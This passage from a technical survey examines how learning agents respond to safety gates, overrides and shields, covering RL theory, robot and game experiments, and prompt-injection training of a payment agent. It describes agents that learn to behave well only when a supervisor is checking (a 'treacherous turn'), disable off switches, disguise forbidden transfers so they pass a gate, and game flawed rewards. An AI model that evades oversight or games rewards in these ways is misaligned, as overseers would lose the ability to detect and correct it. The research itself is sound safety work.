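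Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if its policy still approaches the one that would be best without further interruptions. They proved that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, has this property. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, has it only after a small change. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents that learn at the same time.

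A safely interruptible agent does not learn to avoid interruptions, so it keeps proposing whatever its reward favours, and the gate's log keeps recording those proposals. This is useful to anyone reading the log. The drawback is that the agent learns nothing from the gate, so if its reward favours a forbidden transfer, it will go on proposing it.

### The policy as specified and the policy as executed

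Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, generalised this work to almost any kind of override. They started from the Markov decision process, the usual model of reinforcement learning. At each step, the environment is in a state s and the agent takes an action a. The state and action determine the reward R(s, a) and the probabilities of the next state. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) that the agent chooses action a in state s. The standard model assumes that the chosen action is always carried out.

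A modified-action Markov decision process drops this assumption. It adds a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a is executed in state s when the policy is π. Langlois and Everitt call π the virtual policy and the behaviour that results the empirical policy. The virtual policy generates the proposals, and P_A describes the gate. For a gate that permits only certain actions, the function is

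P_A(a | π, s) = π(a | s) / Z if a is permitted in state s, and 0 otherwise

where Z is the total probability that the policy gives to permitted actions. Suppose the payment agent proposes paying Anna Berg with probability 70%, the landlord with 20% and a stranger with 10%. Then Z is 0.9, and the system pays Anna Berg 77.8% of the time, the landlord 22.2% and the stranger never. A different policy that proposed exactly those percentages unaided would leave the same record of payments. Only the gate's own log could tell the two apart. If the gate draws a new proposal whenever it rejects one, it rejects the first draw 10% of the time under one policy and never under the other.

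Because P_A depends on the whole policy, not just on the current proposal, it can also describe a supervisor who checks how the policy would act in another situation, or who examines a neural network's internal activity before letting the network act.

### Two ways to avoid an override

Langlois and Everitt distinguish two incentives that training can create. An adversarial state incentive favours steering towards situations where the gate constrains the agent less, for instance by hiding from a supervisor or disabling an off switch. An adversarial policy incentive favours proposals that do not set off the gate in the current situation. The payment agent would follow a state incentive if it added an attacker to the list of named recipients, and a policy incentive if it used Anna Berg's name to disguise the transfer.

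An agent can avoid setting off the gate by no longer proposing forbidden transfers or by learning to get them past the detector. The same incentive rewards both behaviors, so calling it "adversarial" can mislead. Which behavior the agent learns depends on what the gate misses and how much reward each brings. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned filter.

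Both incentives act through training. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) point out in *Discovering Agents* that the training process adapts when a policy's actions start to have different effects, but a policy with frozen weights does not. A policy therefore cannot have learned to avoid a gate that engineers added after training.

Kenton and colleagues also question the cause-and-effect diagrams that Langlois and Everitt used to identify the incentives. One diagram can fit two systems with different incentives, so Kenton and colleagues trust the method only if changing how one part of the environment works leaves the workings of the other parts unchanged. The diagrams aren't needed to tell whether an algorithm takes the gate into account at all, because its equations show this.

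### Four objectives

Q-learning and Sarsa estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s. Both multiply a reward by a discount factor γ, which is less than one, for each further step into the future. They differ in what they assume will happen in the next state, s′.

Q-learning aims at an objective called Bellman optimality:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

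E is the average over possible next states. The maximum covers every action, including those the gate would override, and the equation does not include P_A. Langlois and Everitt proved that its solution is the best policy for the same environment without a gate. The gate does not affect the solution because the algorithm updates the value of the executed action. If the gate replaces a transfer to a stranger with doing nothing, the poor result lowers the value of doing nothing and leaves the value of the transfer unchanged.

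Sarsa replaces Q-learning's maximum with the value of the next action, which behind a gate could mean either the action the policy chooses or the one that is executed. Virtual Sarsa uses an action drawn from the policy and reaches the same solution as Q-learning. Empirical Sarsa uses the executed action, drawn from P_A, so its estimates include the reward lost to future overrides. But when it chooses the current action, it compares the options as though each would be executed. It therefore has the state incentive without the policy incentive. In some environments, its equations have no solution.

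The fourth objective is plain reward maximisation. An evolution strategy, for example, tries variants of a whole policy and moves towards those that collect more reward. It doesn't need assumptions about how the environment works, so any effect the gate has on reward influences what it learns, and both incentives apply.

Leike and colleagues had earlier hypothesised that on-policy algorithms, which learn the value of the behaviour they are following, adapt to overrides while others do not. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, since it is on-policy but does not adapt to them.

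### The Simulation-Oversight game

Langlois and Everitt tested all four algorithms in a small game. The agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. It can then complete the task as intended, exploit a flaw in the reward, or abort. In simulation, the reward is 0 for completing the task and 1 for exploiting the flaw. In reality, those rewards are 2 and 3. Aborting always gives −3. Whenever the agent enters reality, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort.

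Each algorithm had 100 training runs of 10 million steps each, and every run of the same algorithm ended with the same policy. The override rates and average rewards below follow from the rules of the game. The last row adds the policy the supervisor would want.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Episodes with an override | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | 90% | −2.6 |
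| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Exploits | 10% | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 0% | 2.7 |
| Intended policy | Reality | Completes | Completes | 0% | 1.8 |

Q-learning values reality at 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1, or 2.8, and simulation at 1.2, because it calculates as if its exploit will succeed. It therefore chooses reality, where the supervisor stops it in nine episodes out of ten, and Q-learning never adjusts. Empirical Sarsa takes the forced abort into account and values reality at −2.6 and simulation at 0.6, so it chooses simulation. It still exploits the flaw there, because exploiting it is worth 1 and not exploiting it is worth 0.

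The evolution strategy found the policy with the highest reward, which is to complete the task in simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. Completing the task in simulation reduces its reward by 1 in a tenth of the episodes. Langlois and Everitt liken this policy to a "treacherous turn", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI that cooperates until it is in a position to stop. They consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low rewards, because these agents make the faulty reward obvious to the supervisor.

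The evolution strategy exploits the flaw in 90% of episodes and the intended policy never does, yet both have an activation rate of zero. The Q-learning agent's activation rate of 90% is more informative, because the supervisor can tell from it that the gate is running, that the reward favours exploitation, and that the policy has not learned to hide this.

The trend in the override rate can also be misleading. Because of how the software broke ties between equal values, Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa began with the intended policy and earned close to 2 per episode. Overrides became common only as their value estimates improved. An operator who saw this rise might have suspected a fault in training, but the algorithms were correctly learning a badly designed reward.

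The evolution strategy could succeed only because the gate was unsound. The supervisor judged the policy's behavior in simulation instead of the action it was about to take in reality. If the supervisor had directly blocked exploitation in reality, the best policy would have completed the task there, for an average reward of 1.9. A zero would then have reflected genuine avoidance of the forbidden action.

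### Off switches and whisky

Langlois and Everitt also used two grid worlds designed by Leike and colleagues. In one, a supervisor may permanently stop the agent on its way to a goal, unless the agent first presses a button that disables its off switch. The Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa agents did not press the button, but the Empirical Sarsa agent and the evolution strategy did. The supervisor could then no longer interrupt them, so its record would contain no interruptions.

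Ignoring overrides was a disadvantage in the other grid world, where a bottle of whisky gives a small reward but makes 90% of the agent's later actions random. The Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa agents drank it, and the other two avoided it. None of the four algorithms did what a designer would want in both worlds.

A designer can sometimes choose between the two responses. If the training data record the action the agent proposed instead of the one executed, the override becomes part of the environment, and Q-learning takes it into account. To predict whether a policy will learn to avoid its gate, an auditor therefore needs to know both the algorithm and which action the training data record.

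### Conditions that a gate can break

These proofs apply to tabular learning, in which the algorithm stores a separate value for each state-action pair. They show what learning converges to with unlimited experience, provided the agent executes every action in every state infinitely often.

A gate can make that last condition impossible to meet. In the Simulation-Oversight game, the tabular agents acted at random 10% of the time during training, so the supervisor's simulation sometimes showed good behaviour from a policy that usually exploited the flaw, and an agent could act freely in reality about 7% of the time. This let Q-learning learn that exploiting the flaw in reality gave a reward of 3. For a similar reason, Orseau and Armstrong keep the probability of an interruption below one and let it approach one only gradually.

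A sound gate prevents Q-learning from ever observing the forbidden action's reward, so the action keeps its initial value in the table. If that value is high, the policy keeps proposing the action and the gate blocks it every time. If it is low, the policy proposes the action only during random exploration, and the activation rate is zero once exploration ends. This zero reflects an arbitrary initial value, and a single successful attempt with the gate off could change it.

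Overrides can also affect a policy that has stopped learning, if it has a memory. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, extended the modified-action process to simulated drones that navigate with incomplete information. While a supervisor steers the drone, the policy's memory keeps updating on a flight path the policy did not choose. Collisions became more likely after the supervisor handed back control. The best of three redesigned memories, which accounted for the interruption, reduced these collisions by 74%.

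### Policy gradients and language models

None of the theorems above covers policy-gradient methods, which developers mostly use to train language models. These methods adjust the policy directly, making outputs more probable if they led to better results than expected and less probable if they led to worse ones. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) traces the modern versions, including Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), to an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) is one exception. It trained a small language model with Q-learning, treating each of 128,256 possible pieces of text as an action, but a neural network supplied the values, so the tabular proofs do not apply.

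Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search for a policy directly can be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, with an override that favours the actions the policy is least likely to choose. The three available actions gave rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The evolution strategy learned to give the worst action the highest probability, and its average reward was 0.55. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always proposed the best action and averaged −0.46. REINFORCE divided its proposals between the best two actions and averaged −0.54. Langlois and Everitt left to future work the question of why REINFORCE behaved differently from all the other algorithms.

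In robot control research, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) analysed policy-gradient methods behind a gate that replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one (*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*). Many different unsafe proposals lead to the same executed action and the same reward, so the algorithm receives no signal that a nearly safe proposal is better than a wildly unsafe one. They call this effect action aliasing. In their example with a small drone, the proposed actions never became safe. A persistently high activation rate can therefore mean that training did not discourage unsafe proposals, even if the reward did not favour them.

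The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the gate intervenes. A common choice is

h = w · ‖u − u_safe‖²

where u is the proposed action, u_safe is its replacement, and w sets the strength. The penalty steers the policy away from proposals that trigger the gate. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training can stall completely if aliasing affects much of the action range early on. With the penalty, no runs stalled when the algorithm estimated the value of proposed actions, but 1 in 10 still did when it estimated the value of executed ones. So a designer can largely decide whether the activation rate falls, which makes a fall weak evidence unless the operator knows whether training included such a penalty. The proofs by Markgraf and colleagues leave out PPO, however, and concern actions such as motor commands, where one proposal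 can be closer to safe than another.

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) trains tool-using language-model agents with GRPO and updates them only on text the model wrote, including its tool calls. The update would therefore still be based on the tool call the model proposed, even if a gate overrode it.

GRPO compares several attempts at the same task. In its usual form, each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the payment agent makes eight attempts at a bill with a planted instruction. Two propose a transfer to the attacker, the gate blocks them, and they earn a reward of 0. The other six pay the right person and earn 1. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the blocked attempts score −1.7 and the others 0.6, and training makes the blocked proposals less likely. If the gate instead silently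 corrected the recipient, all eight attempts would earn 1, so each would score 0 and the model would learn nothing from the two bad proposals. The same would happen if a blocked agent could try again and still earn full reward.

When blocking does reduce reward, these updates push towards whatever behaviour gets the most reward with the gate in place. This resembles reward maximisation, so we should expect both adversarial incentives. A disguised transfer that passed the gate and received a reward of 1 would score as well as an honest payment. We infer this from the form of the update, and it is not a proven result about language models.

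### Forgetting a hazard after learning to avoid it

If all eight attempts pay the right person, the group contains no example of a forbidden transfer. Once a model consistently avoids a hazard, its training data no longer includes examples of it, and further training may gradually weaken the avoidance.

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, demonstrated this with deep Q-networks, which perform Q-learning with a neural network instead of a table. A table's estimate for a hazard doesn't change unless the agent returns there, but a network uses the same weights for all states, so learning about one can change the estimates for another. These networks typically train on a store of recent experiences, and once the accidents have dropped out of it, nothing corrects the estimates for the hazard. Large penalties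 for accidents do not help, because they drop out of the store too. Training on the agent's whole history only slows the process, because accidents become an ever smaller share of the data.

Their simplest test, Adventure Seeker, places a player on a hill that slopes up to the right. Each turn, the player moves left or right and earns a reward equal to its height, but it falls off if it goes too far. The best strategy is to turn back near the top. The network quickly learned to do this, but with further training it switched to always moving right and fell off again. In Cart-Pole, a standard test in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, the agent kept failing at a constant rate throughout training. An operator who checked either agent during a good spell could have found no failures.

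Replaying the accidents more often did not solve the problem. Lipton and colleagues instead trained a second network, the fear model, to predict whether an accident would follow within a set number of steps. It learned from equal numbers of dangerous and safe states and kept the dangerous ones permanently. The Q-learning target then became

r + max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − λ · F(s′)

where F(s′) is the predicted probability of an accident and λ sets the size of the penalty. On Adventure Seeker, every agent trained this way stopped falling within 14 runs. On Cart-Pole, the warning had to come earlier. With a range of five steps, some agents survived for millions of steps while others kept failing, because five steps before a fall it was already too late to recover. Lipton and colleagues used 20 steps instead.

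The fear model had mixed results on Atari video games. It reduced the number of lives lost in Asteroids, but in Seaquest the agents lost lives about as often as before while scoring more points. Later work, such as *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025), develops the idea further. The evidence of forgetting in Lipton and colleagues' paper comes from small networks in simple games, so it does not establish whether a large language model would forget in the same way, or how quickly.

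A payment agent that keeps training after months without an activation could begin to forget in this way, because its recent data contain no blocked transfers. While a sound gate remains in place, a lapse would appear in the log as a new activation and could provide a new training example. If the operator has removed the gate because it had not activated for so long, the first sign of a lapse would be money leaving the account. Freezing the weights prevents this forgetting. If training has to continue, developers can keep a permanent set of bills with planted instructions and test the agent on them after every update.

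## Tests that switch the gate off: robots and simulated agents

The form of a learning algorithm suggests whether its policies will come to avoid a gate, but most of the proofs cover algorithms that store values in small tables, and robots mostly run on neural networks. Switching the gate off tests directly whether a policy has learned to avoid it. Robots and games suit this test because a simulated crash does no damage.

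### What the comparison measures

For a full comparison, researchers train one policy with the gate and another without it, then test both with the gate on and off. If the gate-trained policy is safe only while the gate is on, it depends on the gate. If it stays safe with the gate off, it has learned avoidance, at least on the inputs tested. The policy trained without the gate is the baseline, since it shows how much avoidance the task's own rewards and penalties teach.

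When the gate overrides proposed actions, researchers can use its log to predict part of what happens when they switch it off. If they repeat a run without the gate, from the same starting point and with the same random numbers, the two runs are identical until the point where the gate first intervened. The share of ungated episodes with at least one action that the gate would have blocked therefore equals the share of gated episodes with at least one activation.

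If the gate is sound, it activates in every episode that would be harmful without it, so the share of episodes in which it activates is an upper limit on the rate of harm without the gate. Park and colleagues' intersection tests fit this pattern.

With the gate off, a run can continue past the first forbidden action, which shows whether the policy recovers or crashes. Turning the gate off is also the only direct way to test a policy whose gate removes options in advance, because such a gate has no activations to log.

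### Why a policy may never learn the hazard

When a gate sits before a neural network, engineers usually remove the forbidden options by invalid-action masking, a technique that Huang and Ontañón studied in 2022. The network gives each option a score z, and the probability of choosing option a is

π(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ exp(z_b)

where the sum covers only the permitted options. Suppose the payment agent gives Anna Berg a score of 2, the landlord 1 and a stranger 3. With the stranger masked out, the agent pays Anna Berg 73% of the time and the landlord 27%. If an engineer removes the mask, it pays the stranger 67% of the time.

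Training with the mask on does not correct the stranger's score. The formula leaves the score out whenever the mask applies, so the result gives no signal to lower it. The score can still drift, because the network uses the same weights for other scores and situations, but nothing pushes it in a safe direction.

A gate placed after the policy can even lead training to reward a forbidden proposal. If a drone's policy proposes steering into a wall, the gate turns the drone aside, and the drone receives the reward for flying past. If the training data record the proposed action instead of the executed one, the algorithm may credit that reward to the proposal to hit the wall.

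Both arrangements also keep the policy out of dangerous situations. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, where a shield has to brake long before the edge. A policy trained behind this shield never practices recovering on the last stretch of road, and with the shield off, its first mistake could take it there.

### Snakes that lost their shield

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tested for dependence in a two-player version of the computer game Snake. A snake wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by cutting its opponent off. At each crossing, the shield calculates the risk that each corridor will lead to a collision within a fixed number of steps, and blocks those that are too risky.

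They trained deep Q-networks for 270,000 steps, some with a shield and some without. An ordinary shield only blocked corridors. An "informed" shield also gave the learner a reward of −100 for every corridor it blocked, the same as for a loss. The strict version blocked any corridor with a risk above 1%, and the permissive version any above 50%. The table shows how many of 1,000 games each policy won after training, for a snake whose rewards encouraged it to cut off its opponent.

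| Training | Wins with a strict shield | Wins without a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 913 | 870 |
| Ordinary strict shield | 906 | 698 |
| Informed strict shield | 919 | 776 |
| Informed permissive shield | 925 | 741 |

The four policies performed almost equally well with the shield on, but when it was off, the policy trained without a shield won 172 more games than the one trained behind an ordinary shield. The policy with the most wins under the shield won only 741 games without it, so the shielded results would have been a poor basis for choosing a policy to run unshielded.

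Wins are an imperfect measure of safety, because a snake can also lose by eating its apples too slowly. With the shield on, the snakes never lost through a collision but still failed to win 75 to 94 games. Könighofer and colleagues therefore counted collisions separately. Every 10,000 training steps, they tested the snakes in 1,000 games without the shield, and those trained without a shield had fewer collisions than those trained with one. The result was similar for a more cautious snake, rewarded mainly for eating apples, although the strict informed shield reduced that snake's collisions substantially compared with the other shields.

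The penalty for blocked corridors helped, but snakes learned to avoid the hazard less well from it than from real collisions. Könighofer and colleagues suggest this may be because an informed shield penalises a choice that might cause a collision several moves later, while an unshielded snake is penalised when it crashes. They conclude that a policy trained with a shield also needs one in use.

### Penalties without a shield

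Another approach is to train without the gate and penalise violations instead. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) tried penalties of 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 on simulated control tasks, including following another car and running an oil pump. They repeated the training and evaluation 10 times for each setting, with 1,000 test runs each time. Without a shield, agents trained with low penalties had the lowest operating costs but broke the safety rules. Higher penalties made agents safer but did not guarantee safety.

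One task was to keep a ball bouncing by hitting it at the right moments. The penalty was 1 for each hit and 1,000 for letting the ball come to rest. The learned controller needed only about 48 hits in two minutes, which was close to the best possible. But it could still let the ball come to rest, so even the much larger penalty had not produced a safe policy.

Brorholt and colleagues also added shields to already trained policies and counted the interventions. For one car-following policy, trained with a penalty of 10, the shield intervened an average of 13.5 times when it chose at random among the safe actions, 11.4 times when it chose actions to avoid further interventions, and 17.4 times when it chose them to reduce cost. The policy was the same each time, so the count depended partly on where the shield steered the car.

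Another agent had the shield from the start of training, and its cost was 39% lower. It could choose only from safe actions, so there were no interventions to count. The lack of a count doesn't show what the agent would do without the shield.

Brorholt and colleagues tested the shields by replacing the trained agent with one that acted at random. They reasoned that a trained agent might behave safely most of the time and so rarely test the shield. In a million episodes with the bouncing ball, the random agent had an unsafe run despite a shield, which had been built from too few simulations. A well-trained agent could have run with the same shield for much longer without revealing the fault.

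### Making each correction costly

The snake experiments combined blocking with a fixed penalty for each blocked option. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, tested a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, and they separated its effect from that of the filter. Their filter uses a control barrier function, h, which is positive in safe positions and zero at the boundary. For a robot near an obstacle, h is the remaining distance. The filter allows a velocity v only if

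∇h · v ≥ −αh

The left side is how fast the remaining distance is changing, and α is a constant. The limit on the robot's approach speed falls as it gets closer to the obstacle. If α is 2 per second and the obstacle is half a metre away, the robot may approach at no more than 1 metre per second. If the policy proposes moving straight at the obstacle at 1.5 metres per second, the gate reduces the speed to 1.

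The penalty has two parts. The first is the amount by which the proposal breaks the inequality, 0.5 in this example. The second depends on the distance between the proposal and the filter's replacement:

1 − exp(−‖v − v_safe‖² / σ²)

With σ set to 0.5, as in their navigation task, this gives 0.63. Yang and colleagues multiplied the sum by 100, so the penalty for the proposal would be about 113. Moving towards the goal at full speed earned at most 20 per step, so an agent that headed for an obstacle and relied on the filter would lose more than it earned.

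They trained four policies to steer a simulated robot around randomly placed obstacles: one with the filter, one with the penalty, one with both and one with neither. The table gives the share of 1,000 random test environments in which the robot reached its goal.

| Training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
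| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The two policies trained with the filter were almost equally successful while it stayed on. Without it, the policy trained with both measures still succeeded in 92.7% of environments, but the one trained with only the filter succeeded in 38.7%, which was worse than the policy trained with neither. This is probably because a policy trained with only the filter can head straight for the goal and rely on the filter to steer it around obstacles, so it never collides with them and doesn't learn to avoid them unaided.

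The penalty accounts for most of the learned avoidance. With the filter off, the policy trained with both the filter and the penalty did only 0.8 percentage points better than the one trained with the penalty alone, which is less than the sampling error of about 1.2 points for 1,000 environments. The gap widened to 4.1 points when Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the robot's movement, with the policy trained with both succeeding in 91.7% of environments and the penalty-only policy in 87.6%. The filter helped most clearly during training, when it prevented violations and sped up learning.

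Yang and colleagues say the policy trained with both internalised the safety constraint. This fairly describes most of its behaviour, but removing the filter still raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%. They also trained a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, with both measures and ran it without a filter. It avoided obstacles even when commanded to walk into them, and it climbed stairs with 30-centimetre steps. These demonstrations on real hardware did not measure how often the robot would fail.

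### Why an optimal policy would need no correction

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, explain why penalizing corrections should, in principle, lead to a policy that never needs them. They subtract the usual penalty, the squared size of the correction times a weight α, from the reward. If the policy had proposed the corrected action itself, the robot would have moved the same way and earned the same reward without the penalty. Any policy that the filter corrects could therefore do better by proposing the corrected action, so an optimal policy would never trigger a correction and all its actions would be safe.

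The argument holds for any positive α, provided that the filter accepts its own replacement actions unchanged and training finds the best policy. The second condition is harder to meet. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues warn that α affects the trained policy in practice and that nothing guarantees the policy will always propose safe actions. The argument also doesn't cover situations that the optimal policy never reaches, because bad proposals there don't affect its reward.

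Their experiments with a simulated drone show how far training can fall short. The task rewarded the drone for flying a figure-eight, but the position limits were 5% tighter than the figure, so following it exactly would have broken the safety rule. They trained policies with the filter on, using four penalty weights, then tested them from 100 starting points. The highest possible return was 250.

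| Penalty weight α | Average return with the filter | Average return without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The policy with the highest return under the filter was nearly useless without it. At weights of 10 and 100, removing the filter barely changed the average return, but the filter was still preventing violations. No policy broke the limits with the filter on, and every policy broke them with it off, though higher weights led to fewer violations.

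At a weight of 10, removing the filter also raised the standard deviation of the return from 14 to 50, so some flights went much worse than the average suggests. A gate-off test has to count violations directly, because a policy can keep earning the same average reward while breaking the safety rule.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also trained policies without the filter and penalised actual violations. These policies received more reward with the filter off than on, because they had not learned to work with it. With the filter off, they broke the limits, as did the policies trained with it.

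### Labelling unsafe actions directly

A learner that does not use rewards can be taught a safety rule through its training labels. In *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025) trained a network to estimate whether an action would help a moving point reach a given goal. A circular danger zone in the middle of the map lay across many of the direct routes. In a step they call clamping, they set the training label to zero for any action that would have moved the point into the zone, as if that action could never lead to success.

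They combined clamping with two kinds of gate. One replaced an unsafe action with the best safe alternative. The other blocked the action and left the point where it was, which they connect to invalid-action masking. They also tested clamping alone and each gate alone. The final test, with everything switched off, covered 5,000 trajectories for each combination, from five separate training runs.

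Almost all versions of their method reached the goal accurately and avoided the core of the danger zone. The paths curved around the zone even with the gate off, which supports the conclusion that the policy had learned to avoid it. Two simpler methods only imitated successful trajectories. Training with the replacement gate helped them avoid the core, but they remained less accurate, and they did worse after training with the gate that left the point in place.

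These imitation results suggest that a learner can acquire avoidance without any penalty if it copies what happened after the gate's correction. A gate that replaces the agent's action produces complete detours to copy, while one that only stops the agent produces examples of standing still at the edge of the zone.

The core had half the radius of the whole zone, so a path could pass through the outer part and still count as avoiding the core. Zhang and colleagues say their result is not a formal safety guarantee.

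### What an unfiltered policy inherits

Dang, Flores Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *HULK*, used Yang and colleagues' method to train a humanoid robot to carry heavy loads. Their barrier function concerns the capture point, the place on the ground where the robot would need support to bring itself to a stop:

ξ = c + ċ/ω₀

Here c is the horizontal position of the robot's centre of mass, ċ is its velocity, and ω₀ depends on the height of the centre of mass. At a height of 0.8 metres, a robot moving at 0.35 metres per second has a capture point about 10 centimetres ahead of its centre of mass. During training, the filter corrected commands that would move this point too far from the robot's feet, and a penalty discouraged the policy from issuing such commands.

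In simulation with the filter off, the policy trained with the barrier balanced better than one trained without it. It withstood pushes of 130 newtons from every tested direction, compared with 110 newtons for the other policy. After a push, the farthest its capture point went beyond the area supported by its feet averaged 16 centimetres, compared with 25 centimetres for the other policy.

Dang and colleagues nonetheless state that the barrier gives the finished policy no safety guarantee at run time, because the policy runs unfiltered. Yang and colleagues' proof assumes a controller whose output satisfies the barrier inequality in every state. The filter ensures this whatever the policy proposes. Without the filter, somebody would have to prove that the network's own output satisfies the inequality everywhere, and successful trials cannot establish that.

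The deployed version of HULK is a further step removed from the filter, because the network on the real robot is a student that learned to imitate two teacher networks, only one of which the filter corrected during training. The student may have copied much of that teacher's good balance, but it could also make errors in situations where the teacher would have been safe.

### What a successful test leaves open

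A policy that passes a gate-off test with no violations in 1,000 independent episodes could still have a true violation rate as high as 0.3% per episode, by the rule of three. That limit applies only if conditions in use match those in the test, and often they will not. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the danger zone was always in the same place, so a policy could have passed by learning to avoid the middle of the map. Moving the zone would show whether it had learned anything more general. Yang and colleagues' test covered more layouts because they randomised the positions of the obstacles, the start and the goal.

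The machine being controlled can also change. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained policies to balance simulated machines while sending as few control commands as possible. A gate predicted the machine's next state and switched to a simple backup controller if the prediction was unsafe. For a pole balanced on a cart, the gate took over in 0.04% of decisions under normal conditions. With the same policy and a machine 30% lighter, it took over in 13.91%. A gate-off test at the normal mass could have made the gate look almost unnecessary. Training on a range of masses removed this sensitivity to mass.

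Haroon and colleagues also trained a policy for a simulated drone. The policy never triggered its gate, even when they changed the drone's mass by 30% in either direction or disturbed its thrust. A run with no activations is identical to one with the gate off, so these results count as gate-off tests for the same conditions. They describe the lack of activations as a property of the policy under the conditions tested, with no formal guarantee beyond them.

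The activation rate stayed at zero partly because the seven disturbances put little pressure on the behaviour that the gate was checking. The gate responded to the drone's tilt, while the thrust disturbances affected its height. A more demanding test would have tried to tip the drone over.

Finally, a gate-off result applies only to the weights that the researchers tested. If training continues, the policy may forget a hazard it no longer meets, as Lipton and colleagues' agents did, or come to depend on a gate. When Yang and colleagues removed the filter, a policy trained with the filter alone did worse than one that had never had a filter. A team that resumes training behind a filter and drops the penalty could therefore weaken avoidance the policy had already learned. None of these experiments measured how quickly avoidance might weaken.

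## Tests that switch the gate off: language-model agents

Developers can also run a language-model agent with its gate off, in a sandbox where transfers move no real money. The results are harder to interpret than a robot's because the forbidden action and the useful one often go through the same tool. A robot loses nothing by keeping away from obstacles, but a payment agent that avoids paying strangers by paying no one can't do its job, even though it makes no forbidden transfers.

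### Training an agent on its gate's verdicts

In *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, Yu used a gate's verdicts to train the agent it guarded, then tested the agent with the gate on and off. The agent was Qwen3-8B, a small model with public weights. It worked on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel and office tasks in which an attacker plants instructions in the data that the agent's tools return. A compiler generated the gate's rules from a one-page security policy for each group of tasks.

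Yu first let the agent attempt the training tasks several times with the gate off, which produced 2,351 runs, and then replayed each run through the gate. In the first of two training stages, Yu fine-tuned the agent on 158 of its own runs that had completed the task without a forbidden call.

The second stage used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of runs. In each of 113 pairs, the chosen run had completed the task without a forbidden call, and the rejected run, from the same task, contained one. Yu cut the rejected run off just after the turn with the forbidden call, so that the example ended on the mistake. For each pair, DPO minimises

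−log σ(β · [log(π(c)/π₀(c)) − log(π(r)/π₀(r))])

Here π(c) and π(r) are the probabilities that the policy gives to the chosen and rejected runs, and π₀ is the policy after the first stage. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a scaling factor, here 0.1. At the start π equals π₀, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the chosen run becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

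An improvement after this training could have come from the gate's verdicts or from preference training of any kind. Yu therefore trained other agents with the same method and the same pool of chosen runs, but picked the rejected runs differently. The table shows results with the gate off, on tasks excluded from training. Results are averaged over three training runs, except those for the untrained agent and the agent trained on successful attacks.

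| Rejected runs used in training | Share containing a forbidden call | Test runs with a forbidden call | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training at all | – | 37.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| None (first stage only) | – | 28.8% | 5.5% | 40.2% |
| Failures without a forbidden call | 0% | 31.9% | 6.5% | 41.0% |
| Any failures | 55% | 20.2% | 1.2% | 45.1% |
| Successful attacks | 54% | 22.0% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
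| Runs with a call the gate would deny | 100% | 10.3% | 0.5% | 39.9% |

The agent made fewer forbidden calls after preference training when more of the rejected runs contained one. Training on failures that contained no forbidden calls brought no improvement over the first stage. Using runs in which the attack had succeeded as the rejected examples worked about as well as using any failed runs, because only about half of the runs with successful attacks broke a rule.

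The number of pairs does not explain the difference. The agent trained on failures without a forbidden call had only 73 pairs, but when Yu also reduced the gate-labelled set to 73, forbidden calls appeared in 6.2% of test runs. The position of the cut may also matter. In one training run, cutting the rejected runs at a random turn led to forbidden calls in 16.9% of test runs, compared with 9.2% for cutting them at the forbidden call. The confidence interval for that difference extends to zero, so the evidence for it is weaker.

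### Results with the gate on and off

Yu tested the same trained agent in both conditions. These figures come from a single training run, so they differ slightly from the averages above.

| Agent | Gate | Runs with a forbidden proposal | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
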